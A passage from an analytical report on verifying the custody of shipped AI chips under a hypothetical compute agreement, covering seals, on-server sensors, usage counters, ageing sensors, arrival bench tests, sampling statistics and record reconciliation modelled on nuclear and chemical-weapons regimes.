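The whole shipment needs about 5 megawatts at full load, roughly the average demand of 4,000 American homes. A host could hardly set up that much power beside a road, though it could use one of its own data centres. A truckload needs only 160 kilowatts, which a towed diesel generator can supply, and a single crate needs 10 kilowatts. The need for power therefore does more to prevent large violations than small ones.

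Inspectors can make all of them harder by sending the servers without their removable power supplies. If each of the 512 servers has six, the crew would take out 3,072 and send them on another truck a day later. At five minutes per server, removing them would take about 43 team-hours, or a little over five hours for eight teams.

However, power supplies are ordinary commercial parts, so a state could have a second set ready. Removing the original supplies proves little unless the inspectors also block the empty bays. They could fix a metal plate over the bays and the power connectors behind them, then seal the plate. A host that opened a crate would then have to defeat a second seal on every server it wanted to run.

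A stricter version separates the chips from the servers. A technician can lift out the baseboard with its eight modules, so the baseboards could travel on one truck and the empty servers on another. The host would then need compatible servers as well as electricity to run the chips. Taking 512 servers apart risks damage and adds work at both ends, so this method suits chips that will be destroyed better than chips that have to run again.

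The choice of rest stop also matters. A guarded car park with a small electricity connection can't power a truckload of servers, and a meter that both sides have checked would immediately show an extra 160 kilowatts. The meter wouldn't register power from a generator, but the inspectors watching the trucks would probably hear it.

### Sensors for heat, current and vibration

A server at full load turns nearly all of its 10 kilowatts into heat, and a closed crate traps that heat. A 130-kilogram server made mostly of steel, aluminium and copper needs about 78 kilojoules to warm by one degree. At 10 kilowatts, it would warm by almost 8 degrees a minute, even if the heat spread evenly through the metal. After ten minutes it would be more than 70 degrees hotter, and the chips would have slowed down or shut themselves off. To use the server for long, the host would have to open the crate or cut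 large vents in it.

A sensor in the crate wall records nothing useful once the server is removed, so the sensors should sit on the server, under a seal, and record three things.

- **Temperature.** A sensor on a heat sink would show a rapid rise when the chips started work. Sunshine on a trailer also warms the server, but over hours rather than minutes.
- **Current.** Eight H100 modules draw up to 5.6 kilowatts. At about 50 volts, that is more than 100 amperes, and a small magnetic sensor beside the conductor could detect it.
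- **Vibration.** Fans produce a steady tone when they run. The road also shakes a server constantly, so two hours of stillness while the truck's tracker reports motion would suggest that the server was no longer on the truck.

The vibration record is useful even if the chips never run, because it also tests the tracker. But a host could cool a temperature sensor or move the device to a dummy on the truck. Using all three sensors would complicate the deception but not rule it out. The device would also need a private key to sign its readings, and both sides would have to examine the device beforehand.

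Some devices will fail, and the chip-hour account shows how many failures the inspectors can tolerate. If the devices on five crates recorded nothing for the entire journey, 1,920 chip-hours would remain unverified, which is 28 per cent of what an unapproved run needs. The inspectors could accept that once, but they should still add the hours to the total, because the host might have caused the failures.

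### Usage counters

A chip could record its use directly, as a car's odometer does. It would store a count of its operating hours in memory that keeps its contents without power, and include the total in its signed attestation report. The inspector would read the total before packing and again on arrival. Any increase beyond the time spent on the inspector's own tests would show that someone had run the chip.

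Today's accelerators keep some records of activity, but the host controls most of them. Nvidia's management software reports the energy a chip has used since the driver last loaded, so reloading the driver resets the figure to zero. Some error counts survive a restart, but an administrator can clear them, and two days of use might add no errors. Solid-state drives normally log their own hours of operation, but a crew can remove them before starting the server. An inspectorate shouldn't assume that the H100 has a lifetime counter its owner cannot reset, and would have to ask Nvidia and then test the answer.

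Engineers have designed counters that resist resetting. Zhang and Tehranipoor (2014), in *Design of On-Chip Lightweight Sensors for Effective Detection of Recycled ICs*, proposed one to detect used chips that fraudsters remove from scrapped circuit boards and sell as new. Buyers can't easily tell these chips from new ones. The counter stores its total in antifuses, tiny elements that start as open circuits and close permanently when the chip programs them. Changing the software can't reopen them.

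Suppose a chip closed one antifuse for every hour of use. Ten years of continuous use would take 87,600 antifuses, or about 11 kilobytes of memory. A host could try to hide use by restarting the chip every 55 minutes, before it recorded the hour, so the chip should also close an antifuse at every start. A four-hour run at the rest stop would then permanently close at least four antifuses.

No one can add antifuses to a finished die. New firmware might create a counter in existing chips, but only if they have protected memory to spare and the host can't reinstall older firmware. Another option is a separate device, such as the secure processor that Scher and Thiergart describe. It would work alongside an AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering, and could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. Counting hours would be one of the processor's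 simpler tasks. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

### How transistors record their own use

Even without a counter, a chip changes slightly as it runs. Bias temperature instability, the ageing that gradually blurs memory start-up patterns, makes transistors harder to switch on. Switching also wears them, because some fast-moving electrons become trapped in the insulating layer. Both effects slow the transistors.

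A ring oscillator, the kind of loop used to fingerprint chips by their circuit delays, can measure this wear. The loop has an odd number of inverters, so its signal keeps switching between 0 and 1 and never settles. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of reliability techniques, explains that the frequency of this switching falls as the transistors wear.

As with those fingerprints, designers compare two oscillators on the same chip to cancel out the effects of changes in conditions such as temperature. One runs or stays under voltage whenever the chip is on, and the other stays off except during brief measurements, so the difference between them mostly reflects wear.

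*Silicon odometer* (2007) made the comparison more sensitive by measuring the beat between the two frequencies. If the fresh oscillator runs at 1,000 megahertz and the worn one at 999, they drift in and out of step a million times a second. If the worn one slows to 998, this happens two million times a second, so a 0.1 per cent change in speed doubles the beat frequency. On a 130-nanometre test chip, the method improved resolution fiftyfold over earlier techniques. *An All BTI (N-PBTI, N-NBTI, P-PBTI, P-NBTI) Odometer* reports a resolution of 0.01 per cent for a later design.

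### The shortest use that sensors have detected

Research on recycled chips gives the best idea of what such sensors can detect. *Performance Optimization for On-Chip Sensors to Detect Recycled ICs* (Shakya, Guin and colleagues, 2015) reports that an early design needed at least a month of use to detect it and a later one needed three days. A third design was claimed to detect use after a few seconds, but it takes up much more of the chip, and its performance, according to the paper, depends heavily on how well the maker calibrates it at the start.

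Shakya and colleagues also simulated 1,000 chips that had run for ten hours. Because of manufacturing differences, a sensor's two oscillators rarely match exactly even when new, so a chip counts as used only if the gap between them exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the maker would have to discard only about 0.1 per cent of new chips. A sensor with one pair of oscillators then misclassified 78 per cent of the used chips as new. With four pairs, from which the maker selects the best before sale, the share fell to 0.4 per cent. The simulation modelled 90-nanometre technology, several generations older than the H100's, so these rates don't apply to AI chips.

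Ordinary memory can serve as a wear sensor too. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) used the start-up patterns of memory in off-the-shelf microcontrollers to tell chips aged for nine days from new ones, with false-positive and false-negative rates both below one in 10,000. The experiment aged the chips in an oven, and heat speeds up wear, so the nine days may correspond to a longer period of normal use. On an AI chip, inspectors would also have to read the start-up pattern before software overwrites it.

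All these experiments compare a used chip with a new one. Most chips in a consolidation would already have run for months or years.

### Two days on a chip that has run for years

*A Built-In BTI Monitor for Long-Term Data Collection in IBM Microprocessors* (Lu and Jenkins, 2012) describes paired oscillators built into the processors of IBM's z196 servers to measure wear. The oscillators reported their frequencies every week, and some of the data came from customers' machines and covered more than 500 days. In one test, small changes in voltage made a single oscillator's reading vary by about 0.6 per cent, while the ratio of the two readings varied by only 0.015 per cent.

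The slowdown in one machine followed the power law B × t^0.174, where t is the time in use and B depends on the chip, its temperature and its voltage. Wear is therefore fast at first and then very slow. Lu and Jenkins caution that quite different parameters can fit their data equally well, partly because nobody knew how much each chip had aged in the factory.

Even so, the formula gives a rough answer for the invented shipment. Suppose that an H100 slows by 1 per cent in its first three years of continuous use. The extra slowdown from 48 hours on the road would be:

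| Use before the journey | Extra slowdown from 48 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33% |
| 30 days | 0.006% |
| One year | 0.0008% |
| Three years | 0.0003% |

The change is about 22 times IBM's measurement noise on a new chip, but only about one forty-seventh of the noise on a three-year-old chip. For *Degradation Measurement and Modelling under Ageing in a 16 nm FinFET FPGA*, Sobas and Marc (2023) built a test bench accurate to 0.009 per cent, which they call the most accurate of its kind, but it is still about 28 times too coarse to detect the change on the older chip. The assumed 1 per cent slowdown may also be too high. After 8,000 hours, or 11 months, their modern chips had slowed by at most 1 per cent, and by only about 0.2 per cent at 25 °C and normal voltage.

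If the noise is purely random, averaging about 40,000 readings before the journey and 40,000 after it would reduce the error enough. Each reading takes half a millisecond, so a set takes 20 seconds. But averaging can't remove an error that affects every reading in the same way. If the chip is a few degrees cooler on arrival, for example, the ratio could shift by far more than 0.0003 per cent.

Recovery is another such error. Shakya and colleagues note that wear from short-term stress partly reverses once the stress stops. A chip that was switched off for two days might therefore arrive slightly faster than it left, while one that had been running might show less recovery. In principle, less recovery is evidence of use, but inspectors would need trials on the same chip model, at the same temperatures, to know how much recovery to expect.

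*An In-Depth Study of Ring Oscillator Reliability under Accelerated Degradation and Annealing* (Diaz-Fortuny, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues, 2024) explains that a host could also hide a chip's use by heating the chip, which can undo this kind of wear, or by deliberately ageing the reference oscillator until the difference disappears. The paper proposes adding oscillators that the factory has already worn heavily. These recover slowly in normal use and much faster when heated, so one that is less worn than expected reveals the tampering. The researchers tested the oscillators on a 28-nanometre research chip with built-in heaters.

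A future AI chip could avoid the problem of age by carrying several pairs of oscillators, one for each journey. Each pair would stay disconnected until an inspector activated it by programming a fuse just before packing, so it would be new however old the chip was. By the same formula, even four hours of use would slow the pair by about 0.2 per cent, though part of this slowing would fade before arrival.

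### What inspectors can do with existing chips

*Silicon Dating* (2020) reports no known systems with hardware for detecting recycled chips by their age, and predicts that such hardware will appear mainly in specialised designs. IBM's monitors show that a manufacturer can build similar circuits into a commercial processor when it wants reliability data. Nvidia may have done the same, but an inspectorate could use those circuits only if Nvidia gave it access, and they would have aged along with the rest of the chip.

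Ranked by how soon inspectors could use them on the invented shipment, the four methods come out as follows.

| Method | Use with existing chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of power | Available now | The host can bring spare parts if it defeats the seals |
| Sensors on the server | Possible after trials on real journeys | The host may move or deceive them |
| Usage counters | Only with new firmware or an added device | The host may restore old firmware or bypass the device |
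| Ageing sensors | Not practical for a two-day journey | Earlier wear hides the new wear |

For the 512 servers, the inspectors would do best to combine the first two methods. They would remove the power supplies, seal a plate over the empty bays and fix a sensor to each server. At an assumed $100 per sensor and $20 per plate and seal, this would cost about $61,000, or 0.05 per cent of the chips' value. If a server arrived with a broken seal or a gap in its sensor readings, the inspectors would record its hours as unverified. They would carry the total of these hours forward to the host's next shipment.

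## Inspecting chips on arrival

When the carrier hands over the 16 crates from truck 14 at the monitored facility, the inspectors still have to confirm that the 128 registered chips are inside, and that they are complete and working.

### The order of the checks

The order of the checks matters because opening a crate destroys the evidence on its seal. Doing the quick checks first also lets inspectors remove suspicious crates from the line early. For each truck, they could proceed in the following order.

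1. They examine the seals and the crate walls before anyone lifts a lid.
2. They count the crates and weigh each one. A scale accurate to 100 grams would reveal that a module was missing, but not that a dummy of equal weight had replaced it.
3. They open the crate and compare the printed identifiers with the register.
4. They check that the server is complete, by looking inside and comparing it with the photographs from registration.
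5. They connect the server to a test bench, where each chip signs a new challenge. The same session tests the chip's memory and speed.

Servers that arrive cold may need several hours to warm up before step 5, because moisture can condense on the boards. The crates can stay sealed during that time. Once a server has passed inspection, somebody has to keep it in sight until the crew installs it or locks it in the store.

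If the bench work takes 20 minutes per server, including start-up, eight benches can test a convoy's 128 servers in a little over five hours. The inspectors could then finish before the next convoy arrived the following day. The benches would draw about 80 kilowatts in total.

### At the shredder

At a destruction plant, inspectors have to confirm each chip's identity immediately before it is shredded. They can't run a challenge-response test on a shredded chip, and its fragments may look much like those of a dummy.

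The crew could process one server at a time on a bench a few metres from the shredder. After its eight chips had answered the challenge and passed the memory test, the crew would switch off the server, lift out the baseboard with its modules and shred the whole assembly while inspectors watched. The next server would go on the bench only after that, so at most eight identified chips would be waiting at any moment. If the plant instead identified a whole truckload in the morning and shredded it in the afternoon, the host would have hours to exchange 128 chips for dummies.

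A reported smuggling case shows that chips can be diverted after they pass inspection. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) cites unnamed sources who said that smugglers obtained Nvidia chips for the Chinese developer DeepSeek from data centres in other countries. The chips reportedly passed an inspection by server-equipment companies before someone dismantled the installations and shipped them to China. If the account is accurate, the inspectors may have seen genuine chips in the right place, and the diversion began after they had finished.

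Testing the whole hypothetical shipment at 20 minutes per server would take about 171 hours with one bench and about 43 hours with four. The plant can skip the speed test because nobody will use the chips again, but it should keep the memory test. Otherwise, the host could remove valuable memory and send the rest to the shredder.

### Testing whether a server is complete

Companies that buy electronic parts already test for counterfeits. AS6171, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, covers methods such as visual inspection, X-ray imaging, electrical testing and opening the part's casing, which destroys the part. The tester rates the risk from the supplier, the part and the product that will use it, then assigns one of five risk tiers, from very low to critical. Higher tiers require more tests.

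Chip inspectors could instead choose the tier of inspection based on what happened during the journey. A server from a crate with intact seals and a complete sensor record would get a quick look inside and the bench tests. If the truck had made an unexplained stop, the inspectors would also compare close-up photographs of every board and X-ray a few modules. A module that didn't respond on the bench would get the highest tier, a full physical examination. AS6171 mainly serves buyers who face commercial fraud, such as old chips sold as new, so an inspectorate would need to test its methods on fakes made with a state's resources.

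A visual comparison quickly reveals an empty slot, a missing network card or a board with different solder joints, but it can't show what is inside a package. Labels don't reliably identify the contents either. In the Supermicro case, dummies allegedly carried genuine labels. Conversely, the US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a criminal complaint alleging that workers in US warehouses replaced the labels on Nvidia processors with ones bearing the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", before export.

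X-rays show parts hidden inside the package, including the memory stacks and many of the connections. Nvidia's design has space for six stacks but the H100 uses only five, so inspectors would compare the image with one of a known genuine module. A technician would first have to remove the metal heat sink, which would obscure the image. At an assumed 30 minutes per module, X-raying all 4,096 would take about 2,000 hours.

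For working chips, a memory test is faster and needs no dismantling. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with 16 gigabytes in each stack. The capacity that the driver reports proves little, for the same reason that the serial number it reports proves little, so a better test makes the chip use the memory.

1. The inspector's computer fills almost all of each chip's memory with random data, which the chip can't compress or recreate from a formula. Over a link that carries 12.5 gigabytes per second, filling eight chips takes about 51 seconds.
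2. The computer sends a new random number. The chip combines it with everything in its memory and returns a short checksum, which the computer compares with the correct answer.
3. The computer repeats this 100 times and measures how long it takes.

The timing prevents the host from storing the missing part in the server's ordinary memory. An H100 can read its own memory at about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so 100 passes take around 2.4 seconds. The connection to the server's memory carries only about 64 gigabytes per second, so if one stack were missing, fetching its 16 gigabytes 100 times would take at least 25 seconds.

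The inspectors then test the processor with a short standard workload, such as a calculation of 10^17 operations that starts from a new random number. An H100 working at 70 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed would finish in about 2.4 minutes, while an older A100 would need about 7.6 minutes. The inspectors would compare the result with one from a reference chip. A second run that makes the eight chips exchange data would test the links between them.

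The bench needs a power meter, and its only outside network connection should be to the inspector's computer. Eight busy H100s draw several kilowatts, so a server that returns correct answers while drawing only one kilowatt is probably getting them from another computer.

Some chips that nobody has tampered with will fail these tests after two days in transit. Harack and colleagues point out that AI chips often develop faults or stop working entirely, so a lost connection isn't reliable evidence of tampering. The inspectors should first try the module in another server, then compare its physical fingerprint with the register.

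### The reported trade in removed memory

Inspectors should test the memory as carefully as the processor because the memory is valuable on its own. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) puts it at half of an AI chip's production cost, and news reports from November 2026 suggest that people are already taking chip packages apart to get it.

The reports stem from a 2 November article in The Information, a US technology news site. According to SBS News' Korean summary, *한국산 HBM 빼돌리는 중국 업자 "이건 애국"…수법은?*, smugglers package memory made by Samsung and SK hynix with cheap server processors, because US export rules classify the package by its processor. Technicians in China then melt the solder, remove the memory and discard the processors. Too much heat can warp or crack the memory stacks, and many attempts fail. One broker said the price of a stack of HBM3E, a recent generation, had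 risen from a few hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year.

These claims remain unconfirmed. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* notes that the article relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips* could not verify the account and reports that no agency has publicly confirmed it. A Russian summary, *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026), reports that South Korean customs had found about $560 million in trade violations by May 2026, but only about a third involved strategic goods, a category that includes much more than memory.

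People in the industry also disagree about whether the method works. In April 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis described a similar trade involving Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese chip-design company. Its analysts suspected that the packages used weak, low-temperature solder so that the HBM would come off easily (part of the article appears in a forum post, *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?*). Faraday denied breaking export rules, and its president said that nobody could recover HBM by desoldering it, TechRadar reports.

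An H100 lacks this convenience, so success with decoy packages wouldn't prove that a workshop can recover usable memory from an H100. The closest evidence is a claim in the Russian summary that brokers also sell chips removed from old Nvidia accelerators. The summary doesn't describe how they remove the chips or how many survive.

Even so, the claim weakens the assumption that a host won't strip a module because doing so would wreck the processor. A host that mainly wants memory may accept that loss. The invented shipment's 20,480 stacks would be worth about $82 million at the broker's price. The real figure would probably be much lower, because the H100 uses an older generation of memory and some stacks would break.

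A stripped module would fail the memory test, so the host would probably claim that it had broken in transit. Inspectors should therefore X-ray every module that stops responding. Weighing it wouldn't show whether a stack was missing, since a stack weighs only about a fifth of a gram. If the host had filled the gap with a plain block of silicon, the X-ray image should lack the fine vertical connections of a real stack. X-rays alone might not reveal a careful imitation. For *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, TechInsights X-rayed a 12-layer memory stack but also cut through it and removed its layers one by one.

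### Changes that no arrival test can find

A chip can pass every bench test and still contain a hidden circuit. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and a few thousand extra ones could stay inactive until they received a secret signal. The tests would miss the circuit because they check only the behaviour they trigger.

As of July 2025, Harack and colleagues knew of no non-destructive way to image every transistor in an advanced chip. A laboratory could in theory photograph the top layer with a scanning microscope, remove it and repeat this through dozens of layers, but that would destroy the chip. They also knew of no way to prove that two chips are identical, so dismantling one sample doesn't establish that the others are safe. The problem applies mainly to advanced chips, since laboratories can reliably image older, single-layer designs with much larger features.

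X-ray imaging is improving. Physicists have used synchrotrons (building-sized particle accelerators) to make very detailed images of small samples from modern chips. Imaging a small sample is still far from checking a whole H100 die, and an inspectorate would need to repeat the whole-die check 4,096 times.

Destroying a random sample would be an expensive substitute. If the host had altered 16 chips, a laboratory that took ten chips apart, at a cost of about $310,000, would have only a 4 per cent chance of choosing an altered one. To have a 95 per cent chance, it would have to destroy about 700 chips worth roughly $22 million, and it might still overlook the change.

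Harack and colleagues suggest random inspection can be useful when a host would have to alter many chips to gain anything. They consider it inadequate when a single altered chip could compromise a larger system, for example by giving an outsider access to the data on every connected chip. To counter that threat, the parties would have to supervise the chip's manufacture or design the monitored facility so that its security doesn't depend on the AI chips. Designing the facility this way seems more practical, because manufacturers guard their chip designs closely and supervision would come too late for chips that already exist.

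### How many chips to check

Inspectors short of time might check only a random sample. Suppose the host has replaced d of the N chips with dummies and the inspectors check n. They miss the fraud only if all d dummies are among the N − n chips they leave unchecked.

The chance that one particular dummy is among them is (N − n)/N. If it is, the chance that the next one is too is (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these d fractions gives the chance of missing every dummy. When d is much smaller than N, the fractions are nearly equal, so the result is approximately:

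P(miss) ≈ (1 − n/N)^d

For a 95 per cent chance of detection, P(miss) must be 0.05, which gives:

n ≈ N × (1 − 0.05^(1/d))

If 16 of 4,096 chips are dummies, inspectors need to check about 699 chips, or (1 − 0.05^(1/16)) × 4,096, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. Detecting a smaller loss requires a much larger sample.

| Dummies among the 4,096 chips | Chips to check for a 95% chance of detection |
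|---|---|
| 1 | 3,892 |
| 16 | 699 |
| 128 (a truckload) | 94 |
| 512 (one per server) | 23 |

Baker's looser goal for chip accounts is to detect very large numbers of hidden or altered chips, and a few dozen checks might be enough for that. But an inspectorate enforcing the draft agreement's 16-chip threshold would have to look for much smaller losses.

The calculation changes if the inspectors choose whole servers, because the host can concentrate the dummies in a few of them. If the 16 dummies fill two servers and the inspectors check m of the 512, the chance of missing both is (512 − m)(511 − m)/(512 × 511). They need to check at least 398 servers for a 95 per cent chance of detection. If the dummies were in 16 different servers, about 87 would be enough. The inspectors don't know which pattern the host has chosen, so they have to plan for two full servers.

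Choosing individual chips instead saves almost no work. A random sample of 699 chips would be spread over about 398 servers, so the crew would have to unpack and start nearly as many machines as before. The next table compares the options, assuming that the test detects every dummy and eight benches are available.

| What the inspectors check | Chips checked | Bench time | 16 dummies in two servers | 16 dummies in 16 servers |
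|---|---|---|---|---|
| 699 random chips | 699 | 17 hours | 95% | 95% |
| Every chip in 398 random servers | 3,184 | 17 hours | 95% | Over 99.99% |
| One random chip in every server | 512 | 21 hours | 100% | 88% |
| Every chip | 4,096 | 21 hours | 100% | 100% |

Starting the servers takes most of the time, so checking every chip electronically takes only about five hours longer than checking the smallest sample. It also avoids disputes about whether a sample was random. If every chip is tested, a test that detected each dummy only 20 per cent of the time would still have a 97 per cent chance of catching at least one of the 16, by the same calculation as for the seals. This assumes that the host has no way to defeat the test every time.

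Sampling works better for monitoring chips in use than for inspecting them on arrival, because inspectors at a working data centre can return and draw a new sample. If each monthly visit had a 20 per cent chance of catching a continuing violation, a year of visits would have a 93 per cent chance. At a receiving dock, inspectors get only one chance if the host can get rid of the evidence after the delivery. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes sampling chips in use and calculates how many inspectors a given set of hardware would need for a chosen chance of catching cheating. Harack and colleagues note that this scheme depends on chips saving snapshots of a model's weights, which requires hardware features that don't yet exist.

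On arrival, inspectors should use sampling only for slow tests such as X-rays. A module that has signed its challenge and passed the memory and speed tests rarely needs such a test. X-raying the roughly 41 dead modules assumed at registration would take about 20 hours.

### Third-party testing under the US H200 rule

The US government already requires independent testing of some AI chips before they leave the country. In January 2026, it eased restrictions on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters can apply for case-by-case approval if an outside laboratory reviews every shipment.

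The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It can't have a financial stake in any party to the sale or benefit from the sale beyond its testing fee. The government can revoke its qualification at any time. The laboratory may test a representative sample instead of every chip. This is stricter than TAPA's sampling rule for trucks because the laboratory chooses the sample, not the exporter.

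Those safeguards would suit an arrival inspection, though a treaty would need a laboratory that both sides accept. The tests would need to change more. The laboratory has to confirm that the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect speed are "at or below" the figures in the application. That makes sense for export control, where the concern is that a chip might be too powerful. For custody, the same test would pass a module with one memory stack missing, because its 64 gigabytes of memory would be below the 80 in the application.

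The rule also doesn't set a minimum sample size. A small sample may be enough to catch an exporter that has misdescribed a whole model, since every chip of that model would exceed the declared figures, but it would probably miss a few substitutes. If 16 of the 4,096 chips were dummies and the laboratory tested 50, it would have only an 18 per cent chance of testing at least one dummy.

The rule lists only performance specifications, although the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the testing would verify the product's "performance and security". The laboratory doesn't have to record each chip's identity. It also tests the chips before export, so its certificate can't show what happened on the way. An inspectorate could adopt the rule's conditions for independence, but it would need to test the chips again at the destination, link each result to the chip's identity key, and require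 the result to match the registered figure within a narrow range.

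## Matching the sender's and receiver's records

After the arrival inspection, the monitored facility has a list of the chips it received. Someone then has to compare this list with the host's list of chips sent and follow up every difference. Nuclear inspectors have done this for decades with material that is much harder to count.

### The shipper-receiver difference

When uranium moves between two countries under IAEA safeguards, the sending and receiving states report the transfer separately. Under the agency's standard agreement, each report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the material moved. The IAEA then tries to match each shipment with a receipt and asks the states about any it can't match.

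Even when both reports describe the same batch, the two weights rarely agree exactly. If S is the amount the sender declared and R is the amount the receiver measured, the shipper-receiver difference is:

SRD = S − R

Inspectors judge the difference against the combined error of the two measurements. If the errors are independent and have standard deviations σ_S and σ_R, the combined error is:

σ = √(σ_S² + σ_R²)

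Suppose the sender declares 100.00 kilograms with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the receiver measures 99.70 kilograms with a standard deviation of 0.20. The difference is 0.30 kilograms and the combined error is 0.25 kilograms. If inspectors investigate any difference larger than twice the combined error, the limit is 0.50 kilograms and this shipment passes. About one honest shipment in 20 would exceed the limit by chance.

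A thief who took 0.20 kilograms from every shipment would usually stay below the limit. Inspectors can counter this by adding up the differences over time. After 25 shipments, the thief would have taken 5 kilograms, while the error in the total would have grown only fivefold, to 1.25 kilograms. But if one of the scales always reads slightly low, that error builds up as steadily as a theft would.

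### Zero tolerance and typing mistakes

For chips, both standard deviations are zero and so is the limit, so every missing chip needs an explanation.

The totals can match even if some chips were swapped, so the inspectors have to compare the chips' identities. They look for chips that the host sent but the facility didn't receive, and for chips that the facility received but the host didn't list.

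Most of the differences between the two records in an honest shipment would probably be clerical errors. If staff typed all 4,096 serial numbers at both ends and got one in 100 wrong, there would be about 82 mismatches. If computers recorded the identity keys of working chips and staff typed only the serial numbers of the 41 dead modules, the expected number would fall to about 0.8. A check digit, calculated from the rest of the serial number, would catch most of the remaining typing mistakes.

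Inspectors who find many clerical errors may write off a missing chip as another one. A million chips would fill 244 shipments of this size, so a host that diverted one chip from each would end up with 244, about 15 times the draft agreement's 16-chip threshold.

### Mismatched declarations of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows trade in chemicals that have industrial uses but could also help someone make a weapon. It lists many of them in Schedules 2 and 3. Importing and exporting states separately declare their yearly trade in the listed chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which compares the figures.

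The sender's and receiver's figures for chemical transfers usually disagree. OPCW (2025) found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold in 2023, or 70 per cent. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives 581 of 817, or 71 per cent, for 2019. The share was 68 per cent in 2014, according to OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2017* (2018), so years of follow-up letters, technical help and new customs codes have not reduced it.

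This is despite a generous tolerance, as OPCW ignores differences of up to 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical. In an example from OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022), one state declares exports of 55 tonnes and the other declares imports of 20. The exporter then finds it recorded 20 tonnes under the wrong chemical. Correcting this cuts the difference from 35 tonnes to 15, which no longer counts as a discrepancy even though nobody has explained the remaining 15 tonnes.

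The OPCW says drafting errors are one of the most frequent causes of discrepancies. People mistype figures, confuse kilograms with tonnes, or read "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half tonnes because their country uses a decimal comma. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January appears in different years' declarations and causes a discrepancy in both years. Some exporters name a country that the goods only passed through. Others ship through a free port whose government doesn't know about the transfer, a problem that chip inspectors would also face at hubs like Kuala Lumpur's airport.

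The guidance doesn't give a percentage for each cause, so it is unclear how many discrepancies are harmless. States can also answer that they checked their data and found no error, in which case their original figure stands.

Disagreement over terms has also contributed. According to the World Trade Organization (WTO), the convention's members had not agreed on what "import" and "export" meant when they made a decision on the matter in 2008. Parties to a chip agreement would need to decide when a chip counts as received. If the sender records the transfer at departure and the receiver records it only after the bench tests, any comparison made in between will show false shortages.

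The records for Schedule 1 chemicals match much better. According to the OPCW, both sides reported 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023, and only the receiver reported the other. States have to give notice of each Schedule 1 transfer, whereas they declare Schedule 2 and 3 trade as yearly totals. This may not explain the whole difference, because a few transfers of very dangerous chemicals also get more attention than hundreds of commercial ones. Still, the comparison is a good reason to report chip transfers one by one.

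### Movement notices under New START

New START, which limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, came closer to a chip register. Every missile and heavy bomber it covered had a unique identifier. The owner kept the record current by including the identifier in notifications of the weapon's movements and changes of status. Inspectors could check the identifier on site, but inspections tested only a small part of the record. buzb.uz's *New START expires* reports more than 25,000 notifications and 300 inspections over ten years, or about 80 notifications for each inspection.

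When a missile moved between two Russian bases, Russia reported both the departure and the arrival, so there was no independent receiver. The United States had to compare each notice with earlier ones, its inspectors' observations and satellite images. An inspectorate would have the same problem whenever chips moved between two sites in one country.

The system also depended on both countries continuing to take part. Baker notes that they suspended inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic, while the IAEA continued its own. Russia then suspended its participation in 2023, and the United States stopped sharing data about its forces. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Nuclear Treaty’s End Jolts Arms Control Debate*, 2026), ending a programme of 18 inspections a year and twice-yearly data exchanges (SAN, *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens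 next?*). The two countries discussed observing the limits after it expired, but the press report cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* left unclear whether that would include verification.

Baker points out that everyone could see Russia's suspension, so it was not a subtle way around the verification system. But the other side's records still went out of date. A chip register would probably go out of date faster, since a host can move a crate overnight. The agreement could therefore treat all of a party's chips as unverified if the party misses a register update, which the draft requires every 90 days.

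### Seven open entries

In the hypothetical shipment, the host's list has 4,096 chips, and the software matches 4,089 of them with the facility's list. The facility's list also has three entries that match nothing on the host's list, so the facility has 4,092 chips, four fewer than the host listed. Of the seven unmatched entries on the host's list, two result from mistyped numbers, one is for a module swapped in a repair, three are for modules in a delayed crate, and one is unexplained.

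Each entry needs a query and a deadline. The inspectorate can base the deadlines on how soon the missing chips could be used for something the agreement restricts. Sixteen H100s need 7.3 days, or about 117 chip-days, to reach the approval level of 10^22 operations, so seven would need about 17 days. The inspectorate could therefore require that every query be answered or referred to the member governments within 14 days. A missing truckload would reach the approval level in less than a day, so the inspectorate would have to tell the governments immediately.

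| Open entries | Query | Deadline | If there is no good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mistyped numbers | The facility reads the labels again and compares the boards with the registration photographs | 24 hours | Both modules count as missing |
| One swapped module | The host sends the repair record and shows an inspector the old module | 3 days | Inspectors visit the repair site, and the old module counts as missing |
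| Three in a delayed crate | The carrier reports the crate's position and seal number | 1 hour | Inspectors go to the crate's last known position |
| One unexplained | The host, carrier and facility send their records of every step since registration | 3 days | Both sides search by day 7, and the case goes to the member governments on day 14 |

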